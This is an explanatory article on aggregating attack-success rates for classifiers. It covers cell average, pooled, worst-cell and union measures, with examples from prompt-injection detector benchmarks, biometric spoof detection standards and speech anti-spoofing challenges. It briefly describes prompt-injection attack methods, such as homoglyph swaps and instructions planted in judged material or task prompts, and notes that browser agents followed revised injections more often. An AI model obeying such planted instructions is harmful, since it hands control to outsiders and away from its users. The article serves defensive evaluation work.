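# Measuring a classifier's robustness across several attack methods and input channels

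## What is being combined, and four basic ways to combine it

Many computer systems use a classifier to protect something. A spam filter checks mail before it reaches the recipient. A face-recognition gate checks that the camera sees a living face and not a printed photograph. A prompt-injection detector looks for instructions that an outsider has planted in a text to hijack the language model that will read it. Attackers alter their input until the classifier lets it through, so evaluators attack the classifier themselves in several ways and record how often each attack works. This produces a list of success rates, but an engineer choosing between two products usually wants one number. Evaluators can combine the rates in several ways, and the method they choose can change which product scores better.

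### The detector and its two errors

A detector scores each input and flags it if the score is above an operating threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags a web page that scores 0.62 and passes one that scores 0.41. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, uses the simplest version of this setup, in which the detector processes one input at a time, keeps no memory between inputs, blocks whatever it flags and forwards the rest unchanged.

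Such a detector can pass a malicious input or flag a benign one. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. A malicious input that it passes has evaded it, and Shire and Kim count this as a success for the attacker even if the language model that receives the input does nothing harmful. This measures the filter separately from the model, since whether the model obeys the planted instruction depends on the model.

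Lowering the threshold lets fewer attacks through but blocks more innocent inputs. A detector that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero and is useless. An evasion rate therefore means little without the FPR at the same threshold. It also means little if the evaluator picks a new threshold for each attack, because in real use the attack isn't known in advance. Shire and Kim fix each detector's decision boundary before the evaluation and keep it the same across test sets. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors of machine-generated text, likewise avoids re-tuning thresholds on attacked data.

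### The results table

An item is one underlying malicious input, for instance a web page with a planted instruction in it. An attack method is a procedure for altering the item so that the classifier misses it. One example from Shire and Kim's test sets is the homoglyph transform, which swaps letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. A carrier is the format, medium or channel in which the item arrives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, a collection of attacked web pages, supply every page in four carriers: HTML, Markdown, a screenshot, and an accessibility tree, which is the structured outline that a browser prepares for screen readers. (Usage varies. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) uses "carrier" for something narrower, the particular HTML element, comment or header field that holds the instruction.)

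A cell is one attack method used in one carrier. The evaluator presents every item in every cell and records the outcomes in a table with a row for each item and a column for each cell. An entry is 1 if the item evaded the detector in that cell and 0 if the detector caught it.

The table only works if each row tests the same item in every column. Converting a page from one format to another can drop the planted instruction, in which case a detector that passes the page has made no mistake. Chen and colleagues check that the instruction has survived in all four carriers. If it hasn't, they move it elsewhere on the page and check again, discarding the page after three failures. An evaluator who tests each cell on a different set of items can still compute a rate for every cell, but cannot tell whether an item that failed in one cell would have got through in another.

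### Four rules and the attacker behind each

Write $s_{ij}$ for the entry for item $i$ in cell $j$, with $N$ items and $K$ cells. If the evaluator made $n_j$ attempts in cell $j$, the evasion rate of that cell is

$$r_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i s_{ij}.$$

The **cell average** gives every cell equal weight:

$$\text{cell average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j r_j.$$

It is the success rate of an attacker who picks a cell at random each time. Few attackers do this, but the figure is a fair summary of a detector's overall performance.

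The **pooled rate** divides all evasions by all attempts:

$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_i s_{ij}}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

Pooling all attempts gives more weight to cells with more attempts, so it assumes that the attacker uses each cell as often as the evaluator did. Suppose one cell has 900 attempts and a 10% evasion rate, while another has 100 attempts and a 60% rate. The pooled rate is 15% and the cell average is 35%. The pooled rate is the better forecast if the evaluator sampled the attempts from real traffic, but it doesn't describe any real attacker if 900 was just the number of examples that were easy to generate. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, gives a principled version of this weighting. If the defender knows how often the attacker uses each attack, the right measure is the expected error under those frequencies.

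The **worst-cell rate** is the highest rate in any single column:

$$\text{worst-cell rate} = \max_j r_j.$$

This attacker has found out which cell works best overall, perhaps from a published evaluation, and uses it for everything.

The **union evasion rate** goes row by row and counts an item as lost if it got through anywhere:

$$\text{union evasion rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}.$$

In the union, the attacker picks the best cell for each item separately. To do this, the attacker needs either a copy of the detector to practise on or the freedom to send every version and have some blocked. If one caught attempt gets the sender banned, the union overstates the danger.

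If every item appears in every cell of a table, the cell average is at most the worst-cell rate, which is at most the union. Adding a cell for a weak attack lowers the cell average and makes the detector look better, while the worst-cell rate and the union can only stay the same or rise when a cell is added. Unions over different numbers of cells are therefore not comparable, and an evaluator can easily lower the cell average by padding the suite with attacks that never work.

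These quantities have no settled names in the literature. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use "max" for the union, which is the error rate against an adversary who picks the worst perturbation for each input. Dai and colleagues use "max" for the worst-cell rate, which is the error on the single worst attack. To tell which is meant, readers have to check whether the maximum is taken inside or outside the average over inputs.

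Tramèr and Boneh hold that the average shows most clearly how robustness to one perturbation trades off against robustness to another, but that the per-input maximum is the more natural choice for security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also favour the per-input maximum in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They ask evaluators to take the most successful attack for each input and only then average over inputs. They argue that reporting results attack by attack leads to statements such as "A resists this attack better and B resists that one", which give no basis for choosing a defence. They also concede that in practice the single worst attack often gives a figure very close to the per-input one.

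### Ten items, four cells, two detectors

A small invented example shows how much the rules' results can differ. Two detectors classify the same ten items in the same four cells, for example two attack methods in two carriers each.

| Item | A, cell 1 | A, cell 2 | A, cell 3 | A, cell 4 | A, any cell | B, cell 1 | B, cell 2 | B, cell 3 | B, cell 4 | B, any cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
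| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
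| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rate** | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | **30%** | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | **80%** |

The same three items evade detector A in every cell, so its cell average, worst cell and union are all 30%. A different two items evade detector B in each cell, so its cell average and worst cell are 20% but its union is 80%. The pooled rate equals the cell average for both detectors because every cell has ten attempts. B does better than A on the cell average and worst cell, but an attacker who can choose a cell for each item gets eight of the ten items past B and only three past A.

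### Why the cell rates are not enough

Most evaluations publish only the bottom row of such a table, one rate per cell. Those rates confine the union to a range:

$$\max_j r_j \;\le\; \text{union evasion rate} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_j r_j\Big).$$

The union includes every item that evades in the worst cell, so the union rate is at least that cell's rate. It is at most the sum of the cell rates, because the sum counts each evading item once for every cell in which it evades. The union rate also cannot exceed 100%. It must therefore lie between 30% and 100% for A and between 20% and 80% for B. The actual rates are 30% for A and 80% for B, but the eight cell rates alone are not enough to tell which detector is safer against an attacker who chooses a cell for each item.

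It is tempting to fill the gap by assuming that evasions in different cells are independent, like separate throws of a die. The chance that an item fails in all four cells is then the product of the four chances of failing, and the union is what remains:

$$1 - \prod_j (1 - r_j).$$

This gives $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$ for A, whose true union is 30%, and $1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$ for B, whose true union is 80%. The estimate is far too high for A and far too low for B, and it ranks the two detectors in the wrong order.

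Real classifiers usually lie somewhere between A and B. Tramèr and Boneh note that if errors are fully correlated, the union shrinks to the largest single rate, which they treat as the best result a single model could achieve. Their own image classifiers came fairly close to that pattern, with most images either classified correctly under every type of perturbation or misclassified under all of them. Some items may be easy to classify however they are perturbed.

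For text, the overlap can be much smaller. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six decision models, which return a choice, a yes-or-no judgement or a score instead of written text. These models do many jobs besides screening for malicious input, and an attack succeeds if it changes a right decision to a wrong one, but the arithmetic is the same. The test planted an instruction in one of four wordings and one of two places, either the material being judged or the question put to the model, which makes eight cells. The paper reports the success rate for each cell and for the union. The averages and independence estimates below are calculated from the cell rates.

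| Model | Cell average | Worst cell | Union if independent | Actual union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid D1 | 7.3% | 16.5% | 45.7% | 28.7% |
| KEV | 9.6% | 14.0% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Bosun | 20.6% | 37.3% | 84.9% | 47.9% |
| AutoTrust | 20.7% | 39.0% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| Jev | 20.8% | 31.6% | 85.1% | 54.4% |
| OpenJEV | 34.7% | 68.7% | 97.9% | 86.3% |

Bosun, AutoTrust and Jev have indistinguishable cell averages, and assuming independence would give all three a union of about 85%. Their actual unions range from 47.9% to 64.6%. Jev has a better worst cell than Bosun but a worse union. Liquid D1 does better than KEV on average but worse on both the worst cell and the union, and the independence estimate again ranks that pair in the wrong order. The gap between worst cell and union is wide nearly everywhere, so Carlini and colleagues' remark that the two are often close does not apply here.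 They were writing mainly about images, where a single well-tuned attack can find most of the weak points. A handful of fixed wordings is a cruder attack, and each wording seems to catch some items that the others miss.

Each rate counts only the items that its model got right before the attack, so the six rows are not based on exactly the same items, which weakens the comparison.

It also matters which cells go into the union. Planting an instruction in the question requires access to the task prompt, which many attackers lack. Over the four cells in which the instruction sits in the judged material, Liquid D1 has a union of 16.5% and KEV has one of 19.0%. Liquid D1 also does better on the average and the worst cell. Its apparent weakness came from cells that an ordinary outsider could not reach. A union should cover the cells open to the same attacker, and the evaluator has to specify who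 that attacker is.

None of this can be recovered from averages, so evaluators have to keep the item-level results. Testing a thousand items in each of forty cells produces forty thousand ones and zeros, which fit in a small file. Anyone with that file can compute all four measures and recompute them for a different set of cells. *MGTEVAL* can export per-sample predictions with the attack type attached, which is about all that is needed to compute the measures.

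### Attacks that nobody ran

Even a complete table covers only the attacks that the evaluator thought of and had time to run. Adding another attack can break items that survived all the others, but it can't undo an earlier attack's success. The union over tested attacks is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve against those items, and the measured robustness is an upper bound on their true robustness.

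In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) treat this gap as the central problem of testing image classifiers. Their attacks search for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier err. For each image they keep the smallest change found by any attack in the pool, which applies the union rule at every size of change at once. Attacks can miss smaller changes that would also cause an error, so even the whole pool may overestimate robustness but cannot underestimate it, and a bigger search budget can only lower the estimate. It is therefore impossible to tell from a good score alone whether the defence is strong or the attacks are weak.

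Attackers can also mix methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist both small pixel noise and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker could choose either kind of change for each image, and 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, a case the original table did not include.

The lower bound holds only if every 1 in the table is a genuine evasion. False 1s affect the union more than the other measures, because a single one counts the whole row as evaded. An edit meant to disguise a text sometimes changes its meaning, and the classifier's new answer may then be correct. In a separate test with edited texts, Lan and colleagues had two outside language models answer each edited item, and counted a success only if both still gave the original answer. With this check, Jev's union fell from 69.7% to 36.6%. Bosun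 had the lowest union of the six models before the check and the second highest after it.

The largest source of untested attacks is adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks in response to the system, either by studying how the defence works or by seeing what it catches and trying again. Shire and Kim's attacker is static, drawing inputs from a fixed collection that doesn't change in response to the detector. Carlini and colleagues think testing against static attacks has very limited value, since existing attacks were tuned to existing defences and may fail against a new one for reasons an attacker could fix with a little work. Chen and colleagues found much the same with browser agents, which followed revised injections far more often than the originals. The advantages of static suites are that they take little effort to run, are repeatable, and give every detector the same inputs,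 so results from different tables can be compared. Adaptive attacks make that comparison harder because the inputs vary by detector. An adaptive attack can still have its own column, with a 1 for each item on which some revision evaded the detector, but the entry then depends on how many revisions the attacker was allowed, so the evaluator has to keep that number the same for every detector and report it next to the result.

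## Biometric spoof detection: reporting the worst attack type

A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive a biometric system by presenting something fake or misleading to its sensor. An attacker may hold up a printed photograph, replay a video on a tablet or wear a mask of the victim to fool a face camera, or use a moulded finger to fool a fingerprint reader. Many systems therefore run both a matcher, which compares the face or finger with the one on file, and a spoof detector, which classifies it as real or fake. The spoof detector is the classifier under attack here.

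In a biometric spoof, the physical object is the carrier. One person's face can reach the camera on paper, on a screen or on silicone. Each material leaves different traces in the image, so a detector trained on faces shown on tablets may miss silicone masks. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023), the current edition of the international standard, sorts these objects into "species", which are classes of objects made the same way but copying different people. For example, fake fingerprints cast in the same way from the same material belong to one species, whatever their ridge patterns. Each species specifies both the type of object and the method of making it, so it corresponds to one cell of the results table.

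### What the standard measures

The standard has a separate measure for each of the detector's two errors. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks, which is the FPR under another name. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that it takes for genuine. The 2023 definition restricts APCER to attacks "using the same presentation attack instrument (PAI) species", so it is the evasion rate of a single cell. If the detector misses $m_s$ of the $n_s$ attacks from species $s$, then

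$$\text{APCER}_s = \frac{m_s}{n_s}.$$

A test with six species produces six APCERs. The standard defines no pooled or average version. Its one summary across species is the highest rate:

$$\text{APCER}_{AP} = \max_{s \in AP} \text{APCER}_s.$$

$AP$ stands for attack potential, an attacker's level of capability, which includes knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. The measure is a worst-cell rate over the objects available to an attacker at that level.

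ISO/IEC keeps species separate because nobody can draw a representative sample of fakes. A laboratory that tests a fingerprint matcher can recruit typical users, and another group of users should give much the same error rate. But a fake's material, thickness, moisture and age can all change the result. Tens of thousands of species can easily be defined for fingerprints alone, and rates measured on one set of materials don't carry over to another. An average over species therefore depends on which fakes the laboratory made.

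The standard illustrates the problem with two systems and ten species. System 1 catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of every species. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get past it every time, so ISO/IEC judges it worse for security. System 1 would be the better choice if something else kept the tenth species out, such as a guard who would notice a mask. (An attacker who tried all ten objects for each victim would have a union evasion rate of 100% against System 1 and somewhere between 15% and 100% against System 2.)

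A nonzero APCER proves that a species of fake can succeed, but even the highest APCER is not an upper bound, because a more skilled tester might get more of the same fakes through. According to the standard, different laboratories may not reproduce each other's rates.

### The same errors as 2.4% or 40%

Suppose a laboratory tests a face detector with prints, screen replays and masks, and has far fewer attempts with masks because they are expensive.

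| Species | Attempts | Missed | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Replay | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Mask | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All attempts pooled | 2,050 | 50 | 2.4% |

The highest APCER is 40%, for masks, but the pooled rate is only 2.4% because masks make up 50 of the 2,050 attempts. If the laboratory had made 1,000 attempts with masks and the same product had missed the same share of them, the pooled rate would have been 14.3%.

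Pooling can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. A second detector that missed 30 prints, 30 replays and 2 masks would have a pooled rate of 3.0%, slightly worse than the first detector's, but its highest APCER would be 4%, a tenth of the first detector's.

Research papers on face spoofing often reduce the results further, to the average classification error rate (ACER):

$$\text{ACER} = \frac{\text{APCER} + \text{BPCER}}{2}.$$

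Some papers use the highest species rate in this formula, and others use the pooled rate. If the first detector flags 5% of genuine users, its ACER is 22.5% with the highest rate and 3.7% with the pooled rate. The 2023 standard doesn't define ACER, so it doesn't specify which rate to use.

ACER also doesn't show which error a detector makes more often. A detector that misses 40% of attacks and flags 5% of genuine users has an ACER of 22.5%, the same as one that misses 5% of attacks and flags 40% of genuine users. A bank would probably reject the first as unsafe and the second as unusable. ACER weights the two errors equally, regardless of how often attacks occur or the consequences of each error. The standard's relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, new in 2023, has a similar weakness because it adds the rate at which a whole system accepts attacks to the rate at which it rejects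 genuine users.

APCER can mean different things even within one publication. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a comparison of spoof detectors by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mostly reports APCER separately for each type of attack. But when it compares still images with videos, it uses APCER for a rate pooled over 79 attacks of three types. Photo replays make up 54 of the 79, so they largely determine the result.

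### The NIST comparison

In early 2023 NIST invited developers worldwide to submit up to two algorithms each, and 45 developers sent 82. NIST tested them on images it did not share, which showed about 21,000 genuine presentations and 20,000 attacks of nine types. The algorithms used only the picture or video, without extra sensors or asking the user to blink or turn.

NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation. It also tested 27 entries from the same set on detecting concealment, where the attacker wants to avoid recognition. (Ngan and colleagues call this task "evasion", which is unrelated to the evasion rate used here.) To discourage developers from tuning to particular attacks, NIST described only the attack types that several developers' algorithms already detected well and identified the others by number.

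Ngan and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold so that it flagged 1% of genuine images, then measured APCER for each attack type. They call this measure convenience-focused because it limits how often the system inconveniences genuine users. The threshold depends only on the genuine images, so each algorithm has the same threshold for every attack type. For still images in the impersonation task, the table shows the best result on each attack type and the full results of three algorithms. The last three rows are calculated from the published rates, which are rounded.

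| Attack type | Images | Lowest APCER of all 82 | cyberlink-002 | idrnd-001 | kakao-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% (kakao-001) | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| Type 3, silicone mask | 207 | 0% (stcon-001) | 1% | 2% | 49% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% (cyberlink-002) | 13% | 42% | 66% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% (cyberlink-002) | 1.2% | 42% | 6% |
| Type 8, print or replay | 1,417 | 0% (four tied) | 1.6% | 0% | 0.1% |
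| Type 8, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% (idrnd-001) | 60% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| **Pooled** | 9,352 | | 13.0% | 24.6% | **9.7%** |
| **Average over types** | | | **15.8%** | 16.1% | 21.9% |
| **Highest** | | | 60% | **42%** | 66% |

No algorithm led on all attack types, and which one is best overall depends on how the results are combined. Of all 82, kakao-001 has the lowest pooled rate, idrnd-001 has the lowest maximum across types, and cyberlink-002 has the lowest average, though its lead is too small to mean much given the rounding. Nearly half the images are of type 7, where kakao-001 does well. Its failure on almost half the silicone masks adds only about one percentage point to its pooled rate.

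The APCER of cyberlink-002 rises from 1.6% on ordinary print and replay images to 60% on zoomed ones. The ordinary images usually show the edge of the photograph or tablet and the attacker's hands, which the zoomed images leave out. The algorithm may have been relying on the edge and hands more than on the face.

An evaluator who classified attacks by the object alone would treat the ordinary and zoomed images as one species. Cyberlink-002's rate on that species would be about 31%. This would be its highest rate on any species, and cyberlink-002 would replace idrnd-001 as the algorithm with the lowest maximum. NIST combines prints and tablets, and separating them could change the order again. The maximum depends on how finely the evaluator divides attacks into species, though not on the number of images in each.

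Ngan and colleagues also report the reverse, the BPCER when the algorithm misses only 1% of attacks, which they call security-focused. They set a different threshold for each type of attack, which a product in use can't do. With its threshold tuned to prints and replays, idrnd-001 flags 0.01% of genuine images, but with the threshold tuned to type 4 it flags 39.5%. To hold misses to 1% on every type, it would have to use the strictest of these thresholds and flag 39.5% of genuine images.

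By the same calculation, iproov-000 would flag 37.7%, slightly fewer than idrnd-001. Yet at a BPCER of 1%, its APCER is 100% on every type. The algorithm failed to process 1.6% of the genuine images, and NIST counts each failure as a flag. Only a setting that flags nothing could bring its BPCER down to 1%, which would explain the 100%. A buyer could rank this product near the top or at the bottom, depending on which of the two measures they used.

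Concealment was harder to detect than impersonation. The best algorithms missed 62% of type 4 attacks at a BPCER of 1%, so each of the 27 algorithms has a highest APCER of at least 62%. NIST used the same 619 type 4 images in both tasks, and cyberlink-002 missed 13% of them in the impersonation task but 63% in the concealment task. An error rate therefore applies to a particular function of a product as well as to a type of attack.

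NIST then added the scores of four strong algorithms, including the three in the table, and used the sum as a single detector. The combined detector's highest APCER for impersonation was 10%, compared with 42% for the best single algorithm, which suggests that the four often failed on different images. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because NIST chose the four based on their results on the same images.

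The comparison has no union rate, and one can't be calculated from the published rates. NIST also left out injection attacks, in which software feeds a false image directly into the system as if it came from the camera. The 2023 standard excludes them too. A detector could therefore catch every physical object in the test and still be vulnerable to injection attacks.

### Limits per species in certification

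Certifiers have to decide how high an error rate to allow for the worst attack type. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that certifies sign-in technology. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) use the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which measures the whole system. An attack counts as a success only if the fake passes the spoof detector and also matches the victim. The IAPAR can therefore be lower than the detector's APCER, so the two are not interchangeable.

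For biometric components such as a phone's fingerprint reader, FIDO requires an IAPAR of at most 15% at its two lower levels and 7% at its two higher ones. FIDO defines IAPAR for one species at a time, so the limit applies to each species, and a good result on prints can't offset a bad one on masks. The laboratory tests 14 species with 15 people. The vendor sets the threshold, which stays fixed during testing, and the system may reject no more than 5% or 7% of genuine attempts, depending on the level.

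Earlier rules were looser. A draft from January 2018 required a rate below 20% for five of the six species in Level A and three of the four in Level B, and below 50% for the remaining species at each level. A vendor could therefore pass with one serious weakness at each level. The FIDO Alliance tightened the requirement to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% option for a lower level of certification in 2021.

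For remote identity checks, which compare a user's selfie with an identity document, FIDO applies two limits: 7% for each species and 4% for all species together. (It calls both rates IAPAR, although its definition covers only a single species.) The two limits exclude different products. Suppose all 14 species have equal numbers of attempts. A system that accepted 40% of attacks using one kind of mask and no other attacks would fail the per-species limit but meet the overall one, with a rate of 2.9%. A system that accepted 6% of attacks from every species would do the reverse. To meet both limits, a system can reach 7% on at most eight of the 14 species, and if it does so on eight, it must reject every attack from the other six.

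### When the worst species is a rare one

When the maximum is reported, a single species can fail a product. In the invented example, the 40% came from 50 attempts with masks, and a maximum over small samples tends to be too high. A vendor may also object that the attack is unrealistic. A custom mask that takes an expert weeks to make is an unlikely way to break into an ordinary person's phone, and a detector that stops every photograph may be adequate there.

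Certifiers can address the second complaint by grading attacks by effort and reporting a maximum for each grade, as the standard's attack-potential measure does. The testing laboratory iBeta does this, with levels that depend on preparation time, expertise and the source of the fake (iBeta, *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*). Level 2 allows up to $300 of material per species, and typical attacks include silicone, latex and resin masks (iBeta, *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*, 2022). A product must pass Level 1 before attempting Level 2. Grading lets a phone maker ask for the level that fits its likely attackers and a bank ask for a higher one.

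FIDO also sorts species into Levels A and B, but it tests six from A and eight from B for every certificate and applies the same percentage limit to both levels. A higher certificate means that fewer attacks succeeded with the same mix of species, not that the laboratory tried harder attacks.

Within a grade, the evaluator still has to choose between pooling results across attack types and reporting the highest success rate for any one type. iBeta allows a 1% success rate at Level 2, where its test of a spoof detector alone uses 750 presentations from five attack types. With 150 presentations per type, a 1% limit on each type would allow one success per type. A 1% limit on the total would allow seven successes, and if all seven came from one type, such as one kind of mask, that type's success rate would be 4.7%.

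Grading attacks does not solve the problem of small samples. Only more attempts with each species can do that, and the number of presentations grows in proportion to the number of species. The grades also need revision as attacks become cheaper or new ones appear. In 2023, for instance, the FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to the attacks in both Level A and Level B.

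## Synthetic speech detection: averaging error rates versus pooling scores

Some banks and call centres use automatic speaker verification (ASV) to check a customer's identity by voice. An attacker can play back a recording of the customer (replay), have a computer read out text in the customer's voice (speech synthesis), or alter another person's speech to sound like the customer (voice conversion). The ASVspoof challenges compare detectors that protect ASV from these attacks, using shared sets of recordings. The 2015 challenge covered synthesis and conversion, 2017 covered replay, and 2019 covered all three. The fifth challenge, ASVspoof 5, followed in 2024.

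Each challenge tests a detector against many attacks but ranks it by one number. The organisers have changed the calculation several times, partly because their first method used a different threshold for every attack.

### The equal error rate

In these challenges a high score means that a recording seems genuine, so the detector flags whatever scores below its threshold. Raising the threshold stops more fakes and blocks more genuine speakers. At some threshold the evasion rate and the FPR are equal, and their common value is the equal error rate (EER). If $F(\theta)$ is the FPR at threshold $\theta$ and $E_j(\theta)$ is the evasion rate of attack $j$, then

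$$\text{EER}_j = F(\theta_j) = E_j(\theta_j),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the threshold at which the two rates meet for that attack. (Speech researchers often call a fake that gets through a "false alarm" and a blocked genuine speaker a "miss", the reverse of the usage in most other fields.)

The EER is convenient for a competition because entrants submit only scores and don't have to choose a threshold. The evaluator finds the threshold afterwards using the correct answers, although *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015), the organisers' report on the first challenge, calls the EER "threshold-free".

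In 2015 the organisers calculated an equal error rate (EER) for each of ten attacks and ranked the entrants by the mean of the ten. This is a cell average with one cell per attack, but each cell has its own threshold, while a detector in use has a single threshold for all attacks.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector's scores for genuine speech are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fakes from attack 1 always score below 0, and fakes from attack 2 are spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.4.

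A threshold of 0 separates attack 1 from genuine speech perfectly, so its EER is 0%. For attack 2, a threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 0.4 blocks a share $\theta$ of genuine speakers and passes a share $0.4 - \theta$ of the fakes. These shares are equal at $\theta = 0.2$, which gives an EER of 20%. The average EER is 10%.

Pooling combines the scores from both attacks and uses a single threshold. With equal numbers of fakes from each attack, the overall evasion rate is $(0.4 - \theta)/2$. This equals the FPR at $\theta \approx 0.133$, so the pooled EER is 13.3%.

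| Threshold | Genuine speakers blocked | Attack 1 passes | Attack 2 passes | All fakes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.133 | 13.3% | 0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

No threshold keeps both the FPR and the evasion rate to 10%. The average combines the 0% FPR in the first row with the 20% evasion rate in the last, but the detector cannot use both thresholds at once. The pooled EER corresponds to a threshold that an operator could choose. At that threshold, attack 2 evades detection 26.7% of the time, above its own EER of 20%, because including the easy attack lowers the threshold.

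### One attack in ten

The 2015 results depended heavily on one attack, S10, which builds speech by joining short pieces of recorded sound. The other nine attacks generate speech with a vocoder, a program that reconstructs a voice from measurements of it. Entrants had training examples of five of the vocoder attacks but none of S10. The table shows the five leading systems. The EERs for S10 and for all ten attacks come from a later analysis by the organisers, Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues, in *ASVspoof* (2017), and the other two columns are calculated from their figures.

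| System | Mean EER, other nine attacks | EER, S10 | Average EER, all ten | S10's share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.402% | 8.49% | 1.21% | 70% |
| B | 0.008% | 19.57% | 1.97% | 99.6% |
| C | 0.076% | 24.60% | 2.53% | 97% |
| D | 0.003% | 26.14% | 2.62% | 99.9% |
| E | 0.061% | 26.39% | 2.69% | 98% |

System A had the lowest average EER of the five because it did far better than the others on S10. On the other nine attacks it was the worst of the five, with more than a hundred times System D's error. Ranking the five by average EER gives the same order as ranking them by S10 alone. The system with the best average was therefore also the strongest against the hardest attack, but its average was 1.2%, while its error on S10 was seven times as high. Further down, the two rankings differ. System M had an EER of 31.6% on S10, lower than System K's 43.6%, but its average was about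 three times K's because it also did badly on the easier attacks.

Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues themselves warned that a low average error rate may not be the best sign of robustness, because fraudsters would probably concentrate on the attacks that work. They thought the error rate on the most effective attacks may be more representative. This is the argument for reporting the error rate on the worst attack type, as the biometric standard does.

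In the 2015 data, every attack had 18,400 recordings, so pooling gives the ten attacks equal weight, just as averaging does, and any difference between the two results comes from the threshold. Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues recalculated the results and found that the pooled EER was on average 64.9% higher than the averaged EER. Systems A and B kept their places, C and D swapped, and System I moved ahead of E, F, G and H. The only system with a lower pooled EER had submitted yes-or-no decisions, for which the EER isn't well defined, instead of graded scores.

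### From pooled scores to costs

The organisers switched to the pooled EER for the replay challenge to encourage detectors whose scores are more consistent across varying attack conditions, according to Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge*. When error rates were averaged across attacks, a detector could give one attack's fakes completely different scores from another's without penalty. Pooling penalises this. The best entrant had a pooled EER of 6.73%, and the average over all primary entries was about 26%.

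The 2019 challenge made the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) its main measure and kept the EER as a secondary one. *t-DCF* (2018), which proposed the measure, gives two reasons for moving away from the EER. A detector's EER may not predict how well the detector works when combined with speaker verification, and the EER describes a setting that suits few real services. Attacks on a telephone bank, for example, are rare compared with genuine calls.

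The 2015 attacks illustrate the first reason. The speaker-verification system that the organisers tested had an EER of 0.42% against ordinary impostors. A crude voice conversion labelled S2 raised this only to 0.87%, while S10 raised it to 45.79%. If a fake from S2 gets past the detector, it will probably fail the voice match, whereas one from S10 may well pass that too. Both misses count the same in the detector's EER.

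The tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) scores the detector and the speaker-verification system together, across three kinds of caller: the real customer, an ordinary impostor and an attacker with fake speech. As *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) explains, the evaluator takes each type of error and multiplies how often that kind of caller is expected, the cost of the error and the rate at which the combined system makes it, then adds up the products. The evaluator has to set the expected frequencies and costs in advance. This makes the assumptions about the attacker and the service explicit, but a bank with different assumptions would get a different score and perhaps a different ranking of systems.

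ASVspoof 5 has one track for detectors combined with speaker verification and another for detectors alone, set in a scenario where an attacker posts cloned speech on social media. For the second track, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, replace the EER with a simpler detection cost function (DCF). They assume that 5% of recordings are fake and that passing a fake costs ten times as much as blocking a genuine recording. Among 1,000 recordings, one percentage point of FPR then blocks 9.5 genuine ones at a total cost of 9.5, and one point of evasion passes half a fake at a cost of 5. The ratio is 1.9, so

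$$\text{DCF}(\theta) = 1.9 \times \text{FPR}(\theta) + \text{evasion rate}(\theta).$$

A missed fake is weighted ten times as heavily as a false positive, but genuine speech is so much more common that a percentage point of FPR adds nearly twice as much to the DCF as a point of evasion. A detector that flags nothing has a DCF of 1.

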